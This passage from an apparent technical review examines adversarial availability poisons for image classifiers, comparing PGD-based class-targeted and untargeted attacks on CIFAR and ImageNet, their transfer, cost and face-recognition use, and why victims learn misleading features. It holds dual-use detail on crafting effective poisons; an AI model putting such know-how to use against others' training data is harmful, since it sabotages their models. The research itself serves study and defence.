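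Adding augmentation makes only a small difference. Fowl and colleagues tested it with SignAdam, a version of the attack that uses the Adam optimizer to choose the direction of each step. Augmentation lowered the clean accuracy of five victim networks by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues used much stronger augmentation, including colour changes and conversion to grey, to prepare for a victim who uses contrastive learning. The victim's network first learns, without labels, to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. The victim then uses the labels to add a simple classifier. SimCLR, one such method, reached 91.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. An ordinary class-targeted poison reduced this to 48.4%, and one made with strong augmentation reduced it to 39.1% while remaining as effective against ordinary training. Strong augmentation also made untargeted poisons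 more effective against SimCLR, but it weakened them against ordinary training, where the victim's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 29.7%. A poisoner who does not know how the victim will train may have to choose which kind of training to attack.

### What makes the poison stronger or weaker

Fowl and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10. The same network scores 94.56% when trained on clean data. All these poisons are untargeted, and they were crafted with a ResNet-18.

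| Crafting method | Victim's clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps, budget 8/255 | 6.25% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53% |
| SignAdam in place of PGD | 6.17% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 48.40% |
| FGSM | 76.35% |
| Feature explosion | 83.26% |
| PGD, 250 steps, budget 4/255 | 40.14% |

More steps make the poison stronger, with diminishing returns. Going from 50 to 100 steps lowers the victim's accuracy by nearly seven points, and another 150 steps lower it by less than four more. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step and produces weak poison.

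The number of steps may help explain an early disagreement about whether adversarial examples could poison a network. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that Huang and colleagues found that ordinary 20-step adversarial examples did not mislead a network in training, whereas 250-step ones did in Fowl and colleagues' tests. The number of steps seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 50 steps are enough to cut accuracy to 16.53%, so 20 would probably do considerable damage too.

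The choice of loss matters more than the choice of optimizer. The Carlini-Wagner attack in these tests raises the second-highest of the network's raw class scores until it overtakes the highest. It can succeed with only a narrow lead for the wrong class, which may leave less in the image for a new network to learn. Its results also varied widely between victim networks, with GoogLeNet falling to 19.25% accuracy and VGG19 keeping 59.82%.

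Feature explosion enlarges the numbers that the crafting model computes just before its final classification, without pushing the image toward any particular class. The resulting images should be very unusual inputs for the crafting model, yet a victim trained on them still classified clean images with 83.26% accuracy. This counts against the idea that adversarial poisons work simply because the images are unusual inputs for a network.

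These figures depend partly on luck. Fowl and colleagues found that how well an untargeted poison works depends heavily on its starting perturbations, and their published scores come from one of their better sets. On their code page, they recommend particular random seeds and offer a successful set for download. The gap between 6.25% and 76.35% is far too large to be due to the choice of starting perturbations, but a gap of three or four points might be.

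Class-targeted poisons are more consistent, and several other groups have tested them. Fowl and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained on their poison reaches 7.25% accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured 9.5%, Tao and colleagues got 15.70% from their own version with 100 steps, and Liu and colleagues got 19.11% using the original code. Any of these accuracies would make a classifier useless, although Fowl and colleagues' figure is the lowest of the four.

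Part of the variation comes from how the victim trains. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a victim who trained without flips or crops reached 35.90% accuracy, almost twice that of a victim who used them. This may be because the poisoner had prepared the perturbations for flipped and cropped images. But dropping the augmentation helps the victim little, since 35.90% is still poor and the same network reached only 83.93% on clean data without augmentation.

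### Transfer between architectures

The poisoner does not know which network the victim will train, so a poison has to work on architectures other than the crafting model's. Fowl and colleagues made untargeted poisons with several crafting models and tested each on five kinds of victim network. The table gives clean accuracy in percent. ConvNet is a plain convolutional network, and the bottom row is for an adversarially trained crafting model.

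| Crafting model | VGG19 victim | ResNet-18 victim | GoogLeNet victim | DenseNet-121 victim | MobileNetV2 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.86 | 9.71 | 11.44 | 10.64 | 6.82 |
| ConvNet | 15.43 | 10.05 | 11.88 | 10.30 | 7.95 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.66 | 12.42 | 14.84 | 15.95 | 9.60 |
| VGG19 | 20.88 | 18.53 | 21.48 | 23.77 | 17.59 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 85.58 | 81.79 | 80.99 | 80.39 | 77.70 |

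The five victim models reach 92% to 95% accuracy when trained on clean data. Every poison made with an ordinarily trained crafting model severely reduces the accuracy of all five.

A poison crafted with a different architecture from the victim's often works better than one crafted with the same architecture. A VGG19 victim keeps 20.88% accuracy when the poison is made with a VGG19, but only 10.98% when it is made with a ResNet-18. MobileNetV2 shows the same pattern. A poisoner therefore gains more by picking a good crafting model than by guessing the victim's architecture. It is uncertain exactly how good the ResNet-18 is for crafting, because its result comes from a favourable set of starting perturbations.

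Poison crafted with an adversarially trained model fails, as Ilyas and colleagues' test with a robust model had suggested. A change of 8/255 is usually too small to reverse the features that such a model relies on. Fowl and colleagues report only one robust crafting model, so a slightly robust one might still work.

Other groups have also found that poison made with one architecture works on others. Tao and colleagues made their perturbations with a VGG-16, and these worked on VGG-19, ResNet and DenseNet victims. Wang and colleagues made their strongly augmented class-targeted poison with a ResNet-18, and it reduced the accuracy of four other architectures to between 8.9% and 12.1%.

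A small perturbation budget weakens the poison more when the victim's architecture differs from the one used to make it. At 4/255, untargeted poison made with a ResNet-18 left victims with accuracies ranging from 33.99% for MobileNetV2 to 52.97% for VGG19. At 8/255, accuracy varies much less between architectures, and nearly all the victims are close to or below chance.

All these victims are convolutional networks trained from random parameters. In practice, many people start with a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that several related poisons lose much of their strength against pretrained networks. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy when fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 and 61.82% when the images had error-minimizing noise. Some other poisons hardly affected it.

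Li and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already recognizes the visible content well and so depends less on the perturbations. For this case, they designed noise that gives each class its own pattern, which the poisoner strengthens until it can make pictures of other classes receive that class's label. With this noise, the same pretrained network scored 14.40%. Their main comparison does not include adversarial poisons. My guess is that these would hold up better than error-minimizing noise, because they contain features that a pretrained network may already use.

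### Time and hardware

Tao and colleagues compared how much computation is needed for several attacks on CIFAR-10, including DeepConfuse and their own class-targeted poison. They ran them all on the same type of graphics processor (GPU).

| Method | Training | Generating perturbations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | 7,411.5 min | 0.4 min | 7,411.9 min |
| Class-targeted poison, 100 steps | 25.9 min | 12.6 min | 38.5 min |

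DeepConfuse spends nearly all its time training the network that generates the noise. Once trained, the network can perturb 50,000 images in under half a minute, much faster than PGD. At these speeds, a poisoner would have to perturb about 30 million similar images, or 600 datasets the size of CIFAR-10, before DeepConfuse's total time, including training, matched PGD's.

The full recipe takes more computation than Tao and colleagues' version. One PGD step takes about as much computation per image as one pass of ordinary training, so making the poison with 250 steps takes more than training a victim, which Fowl and colleagues do for only 100 passes. They also use restarts, in which PGD begins again from new starting perturbations. Training the crafting model and making the poison took them roughly six hours on four GPUs. They estimate that using a ready-made crafting model and a single attempt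 per image would cut this to about 45 minutes, although they warn on their code page that fewer restarts may weaken the poison.

Large photographs take far more computation to poison. The code page divides ImageNet's more than one million training pictures into 52 parts and lists an estimate of one to three days for each, so the whole job would take about two to five months on a single machine. The images do not depend on one another, so the parts can run at the same time on different machines. After 40 passes of training on the finished class-targeted poison, a victim model reached 1.57% accuracy, compared with 37.58% for the older gradient-alignment attack and 65.70% for clean data.

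Adversarial poisons are slow to make compared with newer methods. Liu and colleagues timed eight attacks on CIFAR-10, and the class-targeted adversarial poison took 40,140 seconds (about 11 hours), the second-longest time. Error-minimizing noise took 1,650 seconds.

Their own method took 40.5 seconds. It crafts the poison with a linear classifier, which multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results, so there is no deep network to train or attack. A ResNet-18 trained on their images reached 12.87% test accuracy, compared with 19.11% for one trained on the adversarial poison. A poisoner who cares only about speed would have little reason to run 250 steps of PGD on a deep network.

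### The need for a clean model

Before perturbing any images, the poisoner needs a network that classifies clean ones well. Fowl and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their method. A social media company could train such a network on its users' photos, but a person who wants to protect a few selfies would need a model that someone else had trained.

The crafting model's training data favors the poisoner in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, the model learns from the same 50,000 images that the poisoner later perturbs. For ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues downloaded a public model trained on ImageNet. They suggest that a model trained on different data might also work, since adversarial examples sometimes transfer between networks with different training sets. The experiments do not measure how much weaker the poison would be in that case.

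A fixed crafting model also lets the poisoner perturb new images as they arrive, without retraining. Fowl and colleagues contrast this with error-minimizing noise, which requires the entire training set at once because the network and the noise develop together. A company that receives new photos every day could more easily use a method that handles each photo separately.

### A test on face recognition

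Fowl and colleagues also tried the attack on face recognition, since much of this work is motivated by protecting people from it. They used WebFace, a large collection of photographs labelled by identity, and followed a test that Huang and colleagues had designed for error-minimizing noise.

They set aside a fifth of the photos for testing and randomly chose 50 people who wanted protection. They used a model already trained on WebFace to make class-targeted perturbations with a budget of 8/255 for these people's training photos. They then trained a new face-recognition network on the altered photos and the unaltered photos of the other 10,525 people.

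The network correctly identified the 50 protected people in 8% of their clean test photos, compared with 86% without protection and 16% with error-minimizing noise. The protection was still incomplete, since 8% is far above the accuracy of guessing at random among more than 10,000 people.

In this test, less than half a percent of the people had altered photos, but the poisoner controlled every training photo of each protected person. Clean photos of strangers apparently did not teach the network to recognize the protected people. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect with their own perturbations on CIFAR-10. When they altered only the bird images, the network failed on birds but still classified the other nine classes well.

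Poisoning gives less protection to a person who has clean photos elsewhere on the internet, because even a small share of clean data can undo most of the damage, as it did on CIFAR-10.

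## What the victim model learns from the poison

A victim model trained on an adversarial poison learns to classify the correctly labelled training images, yet it often does worse than chance on clean ones. Fowl and colleagues argue that the perturbations contain real features of a wrong class, and that the victim learns to associate those features with the label of the image that carries them. Nakkiran's argument about shifted labels implies the same outcome, and Fowl and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 in several ways.

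### From a poisoned dog to a misread cat

Suppose a poisoner uses PGD to perturb every picture of a dog toward the class "cat" but keeps the label "dog". The crafting model then classifies each picture as a cat with near certainty, because it detects cat features where it used to detect dog features, although a person still sees a dog.

The victim starts from random parameters, so it has no prior association between the cat features and cats. These features occur in every picture labelled "dog", so relying on them lowers the training loss, as does relying on the visible dog. Because both lead to the label "dog" throughout training, the victim can learn to use both.

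A clean photo of a cat contains visible content that the victim saw labeled "cat" in training and non-robust cat features that it saw labeled "dog", so the two favor different classes. As a simplification, suppose that visible content adds $v$ to the score of the class it accompanied in training, and that non-robust features add $n$ to the score of the class they accompanied.

| Picture | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" |
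|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training picture of a dog | $v+n$ | 0 |
| Clean test picture of a cat | $n$ | $v$ |

Training pushes $v+n$ up, regardless of how the total is split between the two terms. If $n$ ends up larger than $v$, the victim classifies the cat as a dog. Kumano and colleagues' formula for a shallow network also has one term from the pictures and one from the perturbations.

Dogs and cats are only an example. In their actual CIFAR-10 poison, Fowl and colleagues perturb airplane images toward "cat", so the victim model should classify clean cat images as airplanes.

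This account also explains how accuracy can fall below 10%. On ten equally common classes, a classifier that ignores the image scores about 10%, whether it guesses at random or always gives the same answer. To score much lower, it has to use information about the correct class to give a different answer. Random guessing on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would produce about 1,000 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 30. A victim with 6.25% accuracy gets 625 right, which is far too few to be explained by chance.

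The class-targeted poison reduced the accuracy of all five victim architectures to between 6.22% and 7.25%. An untargeted poison can have the same effect, because PGD moves each picture away from its own class, so the victim seldom sees strong cat features under the label "cat". VGG19 reached 10.98% accuracy when trained on the untargeted poison, which by itself would be consistent with a network that had learned nothing useful.

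### A nearly perfect fit to the wrong images

Fowl and colleagues checked whether victim models trained on the untargeted poison had learned their training set, then tested them on the clean originals of the same images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Victim | Poisoned training images | Clean originals of those images | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.95 | 10.98 | 10.98 |
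| ResNet-18 | 99.99 | 6.16 | 6.25 |
| GoogLeNet | 99.99 | 6.80 | 7.03 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.99 | 7.06 | 7.16 |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.94 | 6.15 | 6.11 |

The network still trains on the poisoned images, whereas TensorClog was designed to prevent training. The victim does equally badly on the clean versions of its training images and on new images, unlike an ordinary overfitted network, which does well on images it has seen. Restoring a poisoned image to its original changes each colour value by at most 8/255, yet this is enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The clean training images are therefore adversarial examples for the victim, just as the poisoned images are for the crafting model.

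A victim with no clean data would have trouble noticing the problem. Ilyas and colleagues had this difficulty with their relabelled sets. Any images they held out for validation came from the same altered data, so a good score on those images was little evidence of accuracy on ordinary ones, and the researchers could not use it to decide when to stop training.

The victim's mistakes are better evidence of which patterns it learned than its near-perfect fit. Any mark that identified the class during training but was absent at test time could produce a similar table.

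### Mistakes that follow the attack

An attack matrix records the share of perturbed examples from each true class that the crafting model assigns to each of the other classes. For a perfect class-targeted attack, each row has a single entry of 100%. If the poisoner pushes dogs toward "cat", that entry is in the dog row and the cat column.

Fowl and colleagues drew this matrix as a heatmap for their class-targeted poison. They then trained a new network on the poison and drew a second heatmap of its predictions on clean test images. They report that the victim confuses exactly the pairs of classes that the attack linked. In their example, the direction is reversed. The attack alters dog images so that the crafting model classifies them as cats, and a victim trained on those images classifies clean cats as dogs. The second heatmap should therefore resemble the first with its rows and columns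 exchanged.

The victim and the crafting model are separate networks with different starting parameters, and the victim trains only on pictures and correct labels, never seeing the crafting model's predictions. The perturbations must therefore have carried information about the class the poisoner was aiming at, in a form that a new network could learn and then recognize in unaltered photographs. A meaningless mark on each class would not do this, because there is no particular reason for clean photographs of cats to contain the mark that the poisoner put on dogs.

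### Changing only the labels

If the poisoned images contain useful features paired with labels that don't match them, relabeling the images should make them useful for training again. Fowl and colleagues kept the poisoned images unchanged and replaced each correct label with the crafting model's prediction for that image. In one version, the new label was the model's top class, and in the other it was the model's probabilities for all ten classes. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, in percent.

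| Victim | Correct labels | Crafting model's top class | Crafting model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 10.98 | 74.95 | 75.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.25 | 78.98 | 75.69 |
| GoogLeNet | 7.03 | 77.72 | 73.57 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.16 | 78.55 | 70.26 |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.11 | 74.33 | 69.46 |

A person would call every label in the last two columns wrong, yet these labels raise a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 70 points. The full probabilities contain more information than the top class, but four of the five networks did worse with them, and Fowl and colleagues do not say why.

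These figures are higher than the 63.3% and 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10, but the tests differ. The accuracies with correct labels come from the untargeted poison, so the new labels depend on which class PGD happened to push each picture toward. Two pictures of dogs may have different new labels, so the visible dog predicts a wrong label less consistently than in the fixed-target experiment.

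Relabelling is little use as a defence because the victim would need the crafting model to find the new labels, and training one requires the clean data that the poisoner is withholding.

In a second experiment, Fowl and colleagues relabeled each image in the class-targeted poison with its target class and deleted all the pictures of cats. The only images still labeled "cat" were airplanes that PGD had perturbed toward that class. A network trained on this set still recognized clean photos of cats, so what it learned about cats came from the perturbed airplanes. In the actual poison, those same airplanes are labeled "airplane".

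The same network failed on frogs and tended to call them trucks. The failure was inevitable because only cats had been pushed toward "frog", so deleting them left no training image with that label. The training set still contained pictures of frogs, pushed toward "truck" and labelled "truck", and the network had evidently learned something from the visible frogs as well as from their perturbations. With no label competing for the frog features, the visible frog led it to "truck". A victim can therefore learn from both the picture and the perturbation, even when the perturbation usually outweighs the picture.

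What the cat features look like is less certain. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues instead that perturbations alter features that people also use, and that this partly explains why networks can learn from pictures whose labels seem wrong. The poison works the same way under either description, as long as a new network learns the features.

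### Information in the labels themselves

The new labels came from the crafting model, so they might help the victim even if the perturbations contained nothing useful. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that this can happen. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to label the training set and removed every image it labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 images, all unperturbed and wrongly labelled, still reached 49.7% accuracy on clean test images.

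Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network was still learning features. A mediocre classifier might link green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A network trained on this mistake learns to link green with "frog", which is often right for real frogs. Wallace's result is therefore compatible with the account of poisoning, but it means high accuracy after relabelling does not by itself prove that the perturbations supplied the features.

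As a control, Fowl and colleagues labelled SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with the CIFAR-10 crafting model's predictions. These labels contain information about how the crafting model sorts images into classes, but the photographs contain no perturbations toward any CIFAR-10 class. Networks trained on this set scored between 30.19% and 40.71% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 37 to 49 percentage points below the same architectures trained on relabelled poison.

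The control still did much better than guessing, so the crafting model's labels do carry some information. But the control changed the pictures as well as the perturbations, and house numbers may be poor material for learning about animals and vehicles. The pictures mattered less in an easier case, where Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label photos of clothing. A new network trained on those labelled photos classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy.

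Engstrom and colleagues point out that Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations provide a closer comparison. The images come from CIFAR-10, and the attacked network predicts the assigned label for nearly all of them, yet a new network learned almost nothing from the perturbations. Perturbations can therefore make a trained network predict the assigned labels without teaching a new network much.

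### Are the poisoned images just unusual?

Fowl and colleagues considered a simpler explanation. Many researchers believe that adversarial examples lie off the natural image distribution, with combinations of colour values that a camera would hardly ever produce. A victim trained only on such images might classify ordinary ones poorly, whatever features the perturbations contained.

The random-noise and feature-explosion tests count against this explanation, because both made images unusual but left victim models with more than 80% accuracy. Neither test is decisive, since an image can be unusual in many ways and PGD might find a more harmful one.

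The relabelling result is harder to reconcile with the simpler explanation, that the poisoned images are too unusual to teach a network anything about ordinary photographs. The relabelled images are pixel-for-pixel identical to the poisoned ones, yet the new labels raised accuracy to 78.98%. A mismatch between training and test images also does not explain why accuracy falls below chance or why the errors follow the attack matrix.

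In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on the class-targeted poison and saved it after every pass through the data. They then replaced the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for the ten classes, and trained the new layer on 5,000 clean images while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The network reached 69.99% accuracy on clean test images. The same procedure on a network with random parameters gave 35.97%.

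The victim's features also became more useful as training went on, while its own accuracy stayed below chance, as one would expect if it was learning real features and connecting them to the wrong classes. A high score in this test is not enough to show this, because networks trained on random patterns shared within each class reached 66.79%. But those networks had useful features only early in training, before the synthetic patterns degraded them.

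A victim who had the 5,000 clean images would gain little from the repaired network, because training only on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 gives higher accuracy. The result is more troubling for a data owner, because a network that fails every ordinary test may still contain usable information about the protected images.

The best ResNet-18 trained on relabelled data still scored almost 16 points below the 94.56% of a network trained on clean data. Unnatural images and visible objects under the wrong labels may each explain some of this gap, but the experiments do not separate the two.

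### When the visible object wins

The account so far requires the victim to rely more on the perturbation than on the visible object. But in one of the 2019 experiments, Nakkiran made relabelled images using ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255, and a network trained on them followed the visible object more often than the perturbation. The class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues, with the same budget, overrides the visible object almost completely.

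The two kinds of experiment are comparable because the clean accuracy of a victim trained on a class-targeted poison is the share of test images that it labels according to the visible object.

| Source of images | PGD steps | Limit on perturbation | Followed perturbation | Followed visible object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran | 10 | 8/255 per value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran | 10 | Total length 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
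| Ilyas and colleagues | 100 | Total length 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Fowl and colleagues, class-targeted | 250 | 8/255 per value | Shown only as a heatmap | 7.25% |

The number of steps is the most obvious difference. Nakkiran's 40.4% accuracy after ten steps falls between the 76.35% that Fowl and colleagues measured for untargeted poisons made with one step and the 16.53% they measured for those made with 50.

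A larger budget can't be the reason. When Fowl and colleagues halved the budget of their class-targeted poison to 4/255 and kept the 250 steps, the victim's accuracy rose to 23.79%. That is still well below 40.4%, although the perturbations were half as large as Nakkiran's. The perturbations that Ilyas and colleagues made were also smaller, a fifth as long as Nakkiran's longer ones, yet the network followed them more often.

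Nakkiran ran PGD for ten steps, each of which moved a colour value by 2/255. A value needed four steps to reach the edge of the budget and another eight to reach the opposite edge, so one that first moved to the wrong edge could not get all the way to the other. This did not matter for fooling the attacked network, but it may matter a good deal for a new network, on which only about half the images had their intended effect. Nakkiran's other PGD images transferred more often, and the network trained on them also followed the perturbation more often. More steps may therefore strengthen the poison by improving transfer, but Fowl and colleagues do not report transfer rates for different numbers of steps.

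Existing theory does not explain why repeated steps would help. In the shallow networks that Kumano and colleagues studied first, the boundary between the two classes is a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, so further steps produce the same form of perturbation as a single one. Their later proof for wide networks assumes a single step. The theory gives a reason why larger budgets would favour the perturbation, but any benefit from repeated steps must come from the more complicated boundaries of deep networks.

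Augmentation while crafting seems to explain very little of the 33-point gap between Fowl and colleagues' poison and Nakkiran's. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, it changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. They ran this comparison only on strong, untargeted poisons, so augmentation might make more difference to an attack with few steps.

Augmentation in the victim's training could matter more. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, leaving out flips and crops nearly doubled the victim's accuracy. Nakkiran's comment gives the settings of the attack but not the new network's training routine, so augmentation could account for part of the gap. But a network can follow the perturbation without augmentation, since Ilyas and colleagues trained their fixed-target network on CIFAR-10 without it. They had also searched over several training settings, and they used a ResNet-50 where Nakkiran used a ResNet-18.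 Either difference could have affected how often the network followed the perturbation.

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) tested ResNet-18 models trained on several availability poisons. The test images included the noise alone and the noise added to pictures from other classes. The models predicted the class that the noise had accompanied in training. Added noise can therefore override a visible object, but these tests do not show how many PGD steps an adversarial poison needs to have this effect.

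The disagreement most likely arises because ten steps produce perturbations that are too weak, or too specific to one network, to compete with the visible object. Nobody has isolated the effect of step count. Fowl and colleagues compared a one-step attack with attacks of 50 or more steps, but they used untargeted poisons, for which no single shift of the labels shows how often the victim followed the perturbation. A direct test would compare class-targeted poisons made with 10, 50, 100 and 250 steps, using the same crafting model, target classes and victim training, and count how often the victim followed the perturbation and how often it followed the visible object.

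## Why a fixed wrong class works better than maximum error

On datasets with many classes, an untargeted poison does much less damage than a class-targeted one, even though it directly maximizes the crafting model's error.

### The size of the gap

The table gives the clean accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-18 victims that Fowl and colleagues trained on each kind of poison.

| Dataset | Budget | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
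|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 8/255 | 36.63 | 1.45 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 45.07 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 4/255 | 40.14 | 23.79 |

On ImageNet, a model trained on the untargeted poison keeps more than half the accuracy it would have had with clean data, while one trained on the class-targeted poison keeps almost none. Even at half the budget, the class-targeted poison does far more damage than the untargeted one at the full budget. On CIFAR-10, the class-targeted poison's advantage is about 16 points at a budget of 4/255, but at 8/255 the untargeted poison is one point ahead.

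That single point means little, because the untargeted figures come from one of Fowl and colleagues' better sets of starting perturbations. Wang and colleagues made the untargeted version of their strongly augmented poison only for CIFAR-10, because untargeted attacks are so unstable.

The 6.25% figure has also caused some confusion. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) attribute it to the class-targeted poison, although they note in a footnote that Fowl and colleagues released only the untargeted images. Sandoval-Segura's group made a class-targeted set with the published code, and a ResNet-18 trained on it reached 8.15% accuracy.

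The difference is easier to see at a smaller budget. In *Self-Ensemble Protection*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tested the class-targeted attack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reached 41.35% accuracy. Fowl and colleagues' untargeted poison needed twice that budget to do about the same damage.

### Where an untargeted attack sends the images

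Fowl and colleagues suspect that an untargeted attack sends images from many classes into the same few wrong classes. If lizards, sharks and spiders all receive the features of one kind of bird, those features are little help in predicting the labels. The victim model then relies on the visible content instead and classifies many clean images correctly. Assigning the target classes by a permutation prevents this because no two classes share a target.

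The formula for the gradient suggests how such a concentration could arise. Let $z_k$ be the crafting model's raw score for class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability it gives that class. For an image with the correct label $y$, the untargeted attack follows the direction

$$\nabla_x L(y) = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y).$$

Each wrong class influences each change to the image in proportion to the probability it already has. Suppose the crafting model gives a picture of a cat a 3% chance of being a dog, 1% of being a deer and 0.01% of being a truck. "Dog" then has three times the weight of "deer" and 300 times that of "truck". If a step raises the probability of "dog", its weight increases in the next step. A small early lead can therefore determine the class the model finally assigns to the image, which may be why the starting perturbations matter so much.

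A class-targeted attack with target $g$ follows a different direction:

$$-\nabla_x L(g) = \sum_{k\neq g} p_k\,(\nabla_x z_g - \nabla_x z_k).$$

Every term raises the target's score. The probabilities determine only which of the other classes the attack pushes down hardest, so even if "dog" scores highest early on, the attack does not move the image toward "dog" unless that is the target.

### An illustration with four classes

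Information theory offers a way to measure how much the added features reveal about the label. Let $Y$ be the correct label and $W$ the wrong class whose features the attack adds. The information that $W$ carries about $Y$, in bits, is

$$I(Y;W) = H(W) - H(W\mid Y).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(W)$ is high when the images as a whole go to many wrong classes, and $H(W\mid Y)$ is low when images of the same class all go to the same wrong class. The feature predicts the label well only if the wrong class is consistent within each class and differs between classes.

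The following example is an illustration and does not come from Fowl and colleagues. Take four equally common classes: bird, cat, deer and dog.

- With a permutation, birds go to "cat", cats to "deer", deer to "dog" and dogs to "bird". The added feature identifies the label exactly and carries 2 bits.
- In a collapse, birds, cats and deer all go to "dog", and dogs go to "bird". Three quarters of the images now carry dog features, which leave three possible labels. The information falls to about 0.81 bits.
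- With random targets, each image goes to any of the three wrong classes with equal probability. Cat features reveal only that the picture is not a cat, which is worth about 0.42 bits.

The same calculation works for any number of classes. In the collapse row below, every class but one maps to the remaining class, which maps to one of the others.

| Choice of wrong class | 4 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
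|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2.00 bits | 3.32 bits | 6.64 bits | 9.97 bits |
| Collapse | 0.81 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Random for each image | 0.42 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.0014 bits |

Under a permutation, the wrong class determines the label, however many classes there are. A collapse or random targets give less information about the label as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, a victim model given only the wrong class would predict the label correctly about 0.2% of the time after a collapse and 0.1% with random targets.

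Real untargeted attacks favour classes that are already close to the image in the crafting model, rather than choosing at random. This can preserve a lot of information. If cats went to "dog" and dogs to "cat", while cars went to "truck" and trucks to "car", the attack would have produced a permutation by accident. Information is lost when several classes share the same nearest neighbour, or when images of one class scatter among several. The table therefore shows why a large number of classes could be a problem for untargeted attacks, but it can't be used to predict a real victim's accuracy.

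### From ten classes to a hundred

ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in image size and amount of data as well as number of classes. CIFAR-100 is a better comparison because it has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, divided into 100 classes. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of poison on both CIFAR datasets at 8/255, using ordinary training with labels and four kinds of contrastive learning. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

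| Victim's training | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, class-targeted | CIFAR-100, untargeted | CIFAR-100, class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6 | 9.5 | 42.7 | 3.2 |
| SimCLR | 41.5 | 48.4 | 11.1 | 25.6 |
| MoCo | 31.5 | 53.8 | 9.8 | 26.6 |
| BYOL | 44.0 | 53.0 | 10.1 | 26.1 |
| SimSiam | 42.8 | 51.1 | 14.0 | 28.8 |

With ordinary training, the two poisons are equally strong on ten classes but almost 40 points apart on a hundred, which is what we would expect from Fowl and colleagues' explanation. An unlucky set of starting perturbations may account for some of the 42.7%, and CIFAR-100 also has fewer images per class, 500 instead of 5,000. Still, this gap and the ImageNet results together are good evidence that untargeted poisons weaken as the number of classes increases.

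The order reverses with contrastive learning, where the untargeted poison does more damage in all eight comparisons, by 7 to 22 points. A contrastive victim uses the labels only at the end. Class-targeted perturbations have an advantage only when training uses the labels throughout, which suggests that the advantage comes from the link between the perturbation and the label rather than from greater strength in general.

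Measurements by Wang and colleagues partly explain why the untargeted poison works better against SimCLR. The researchers compared how evenly the network's features spread out for clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The difference was 0.77 for the untargeted poison and 0.44 for the class-targeted one. Across the 16 attacks they tested, clean accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was larger, probably because a classifier fitted to the poisoned features works badly on the clean ones. The researchers do not explain why untargeted perturbations alter the spread more.

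A gap can also open on CIFAR-10, so the number of classes is not the only factor. Wang and colleagues varied the budget of their strongly augmented poisons and trained victim models in the ordinary way.

| Budget | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.6% | 50.7% |
| 4/255 | 58.5% | 19.7% |
| 6/255 | 44.2% | 12.3% |
| 8/255 | 29.7% | 9.2% |

The class-targeted version does better at every budget, by as much as 39 points. Ordinary poisons of the two kinds tie at 8/255, apparently only because both are strong enough to reduce the victim to chance accuracy. Anything that weakens the perturbations, such as a smaller budget or heavier augmentation during crafting, seems to hurt the untargeted version more.

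### How much untargeted perturbations reveal

We can check the claim that untargeted perturbations reveal little about the label by looking at the perturbations alone. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) separated the perturbations from the pictures, gave each one its picture's label, and fitted simple classifiers to them, such as linear classifiers, which can detect only very simple patterns.

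| Data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Untargeted perturbations | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Class-targeted perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These accuracies were measured on the data used to fit the classifiers, so memorization may have raised them. But the linear classifier reached only 49.9% when it was fitted to the clean images and measured the same way.

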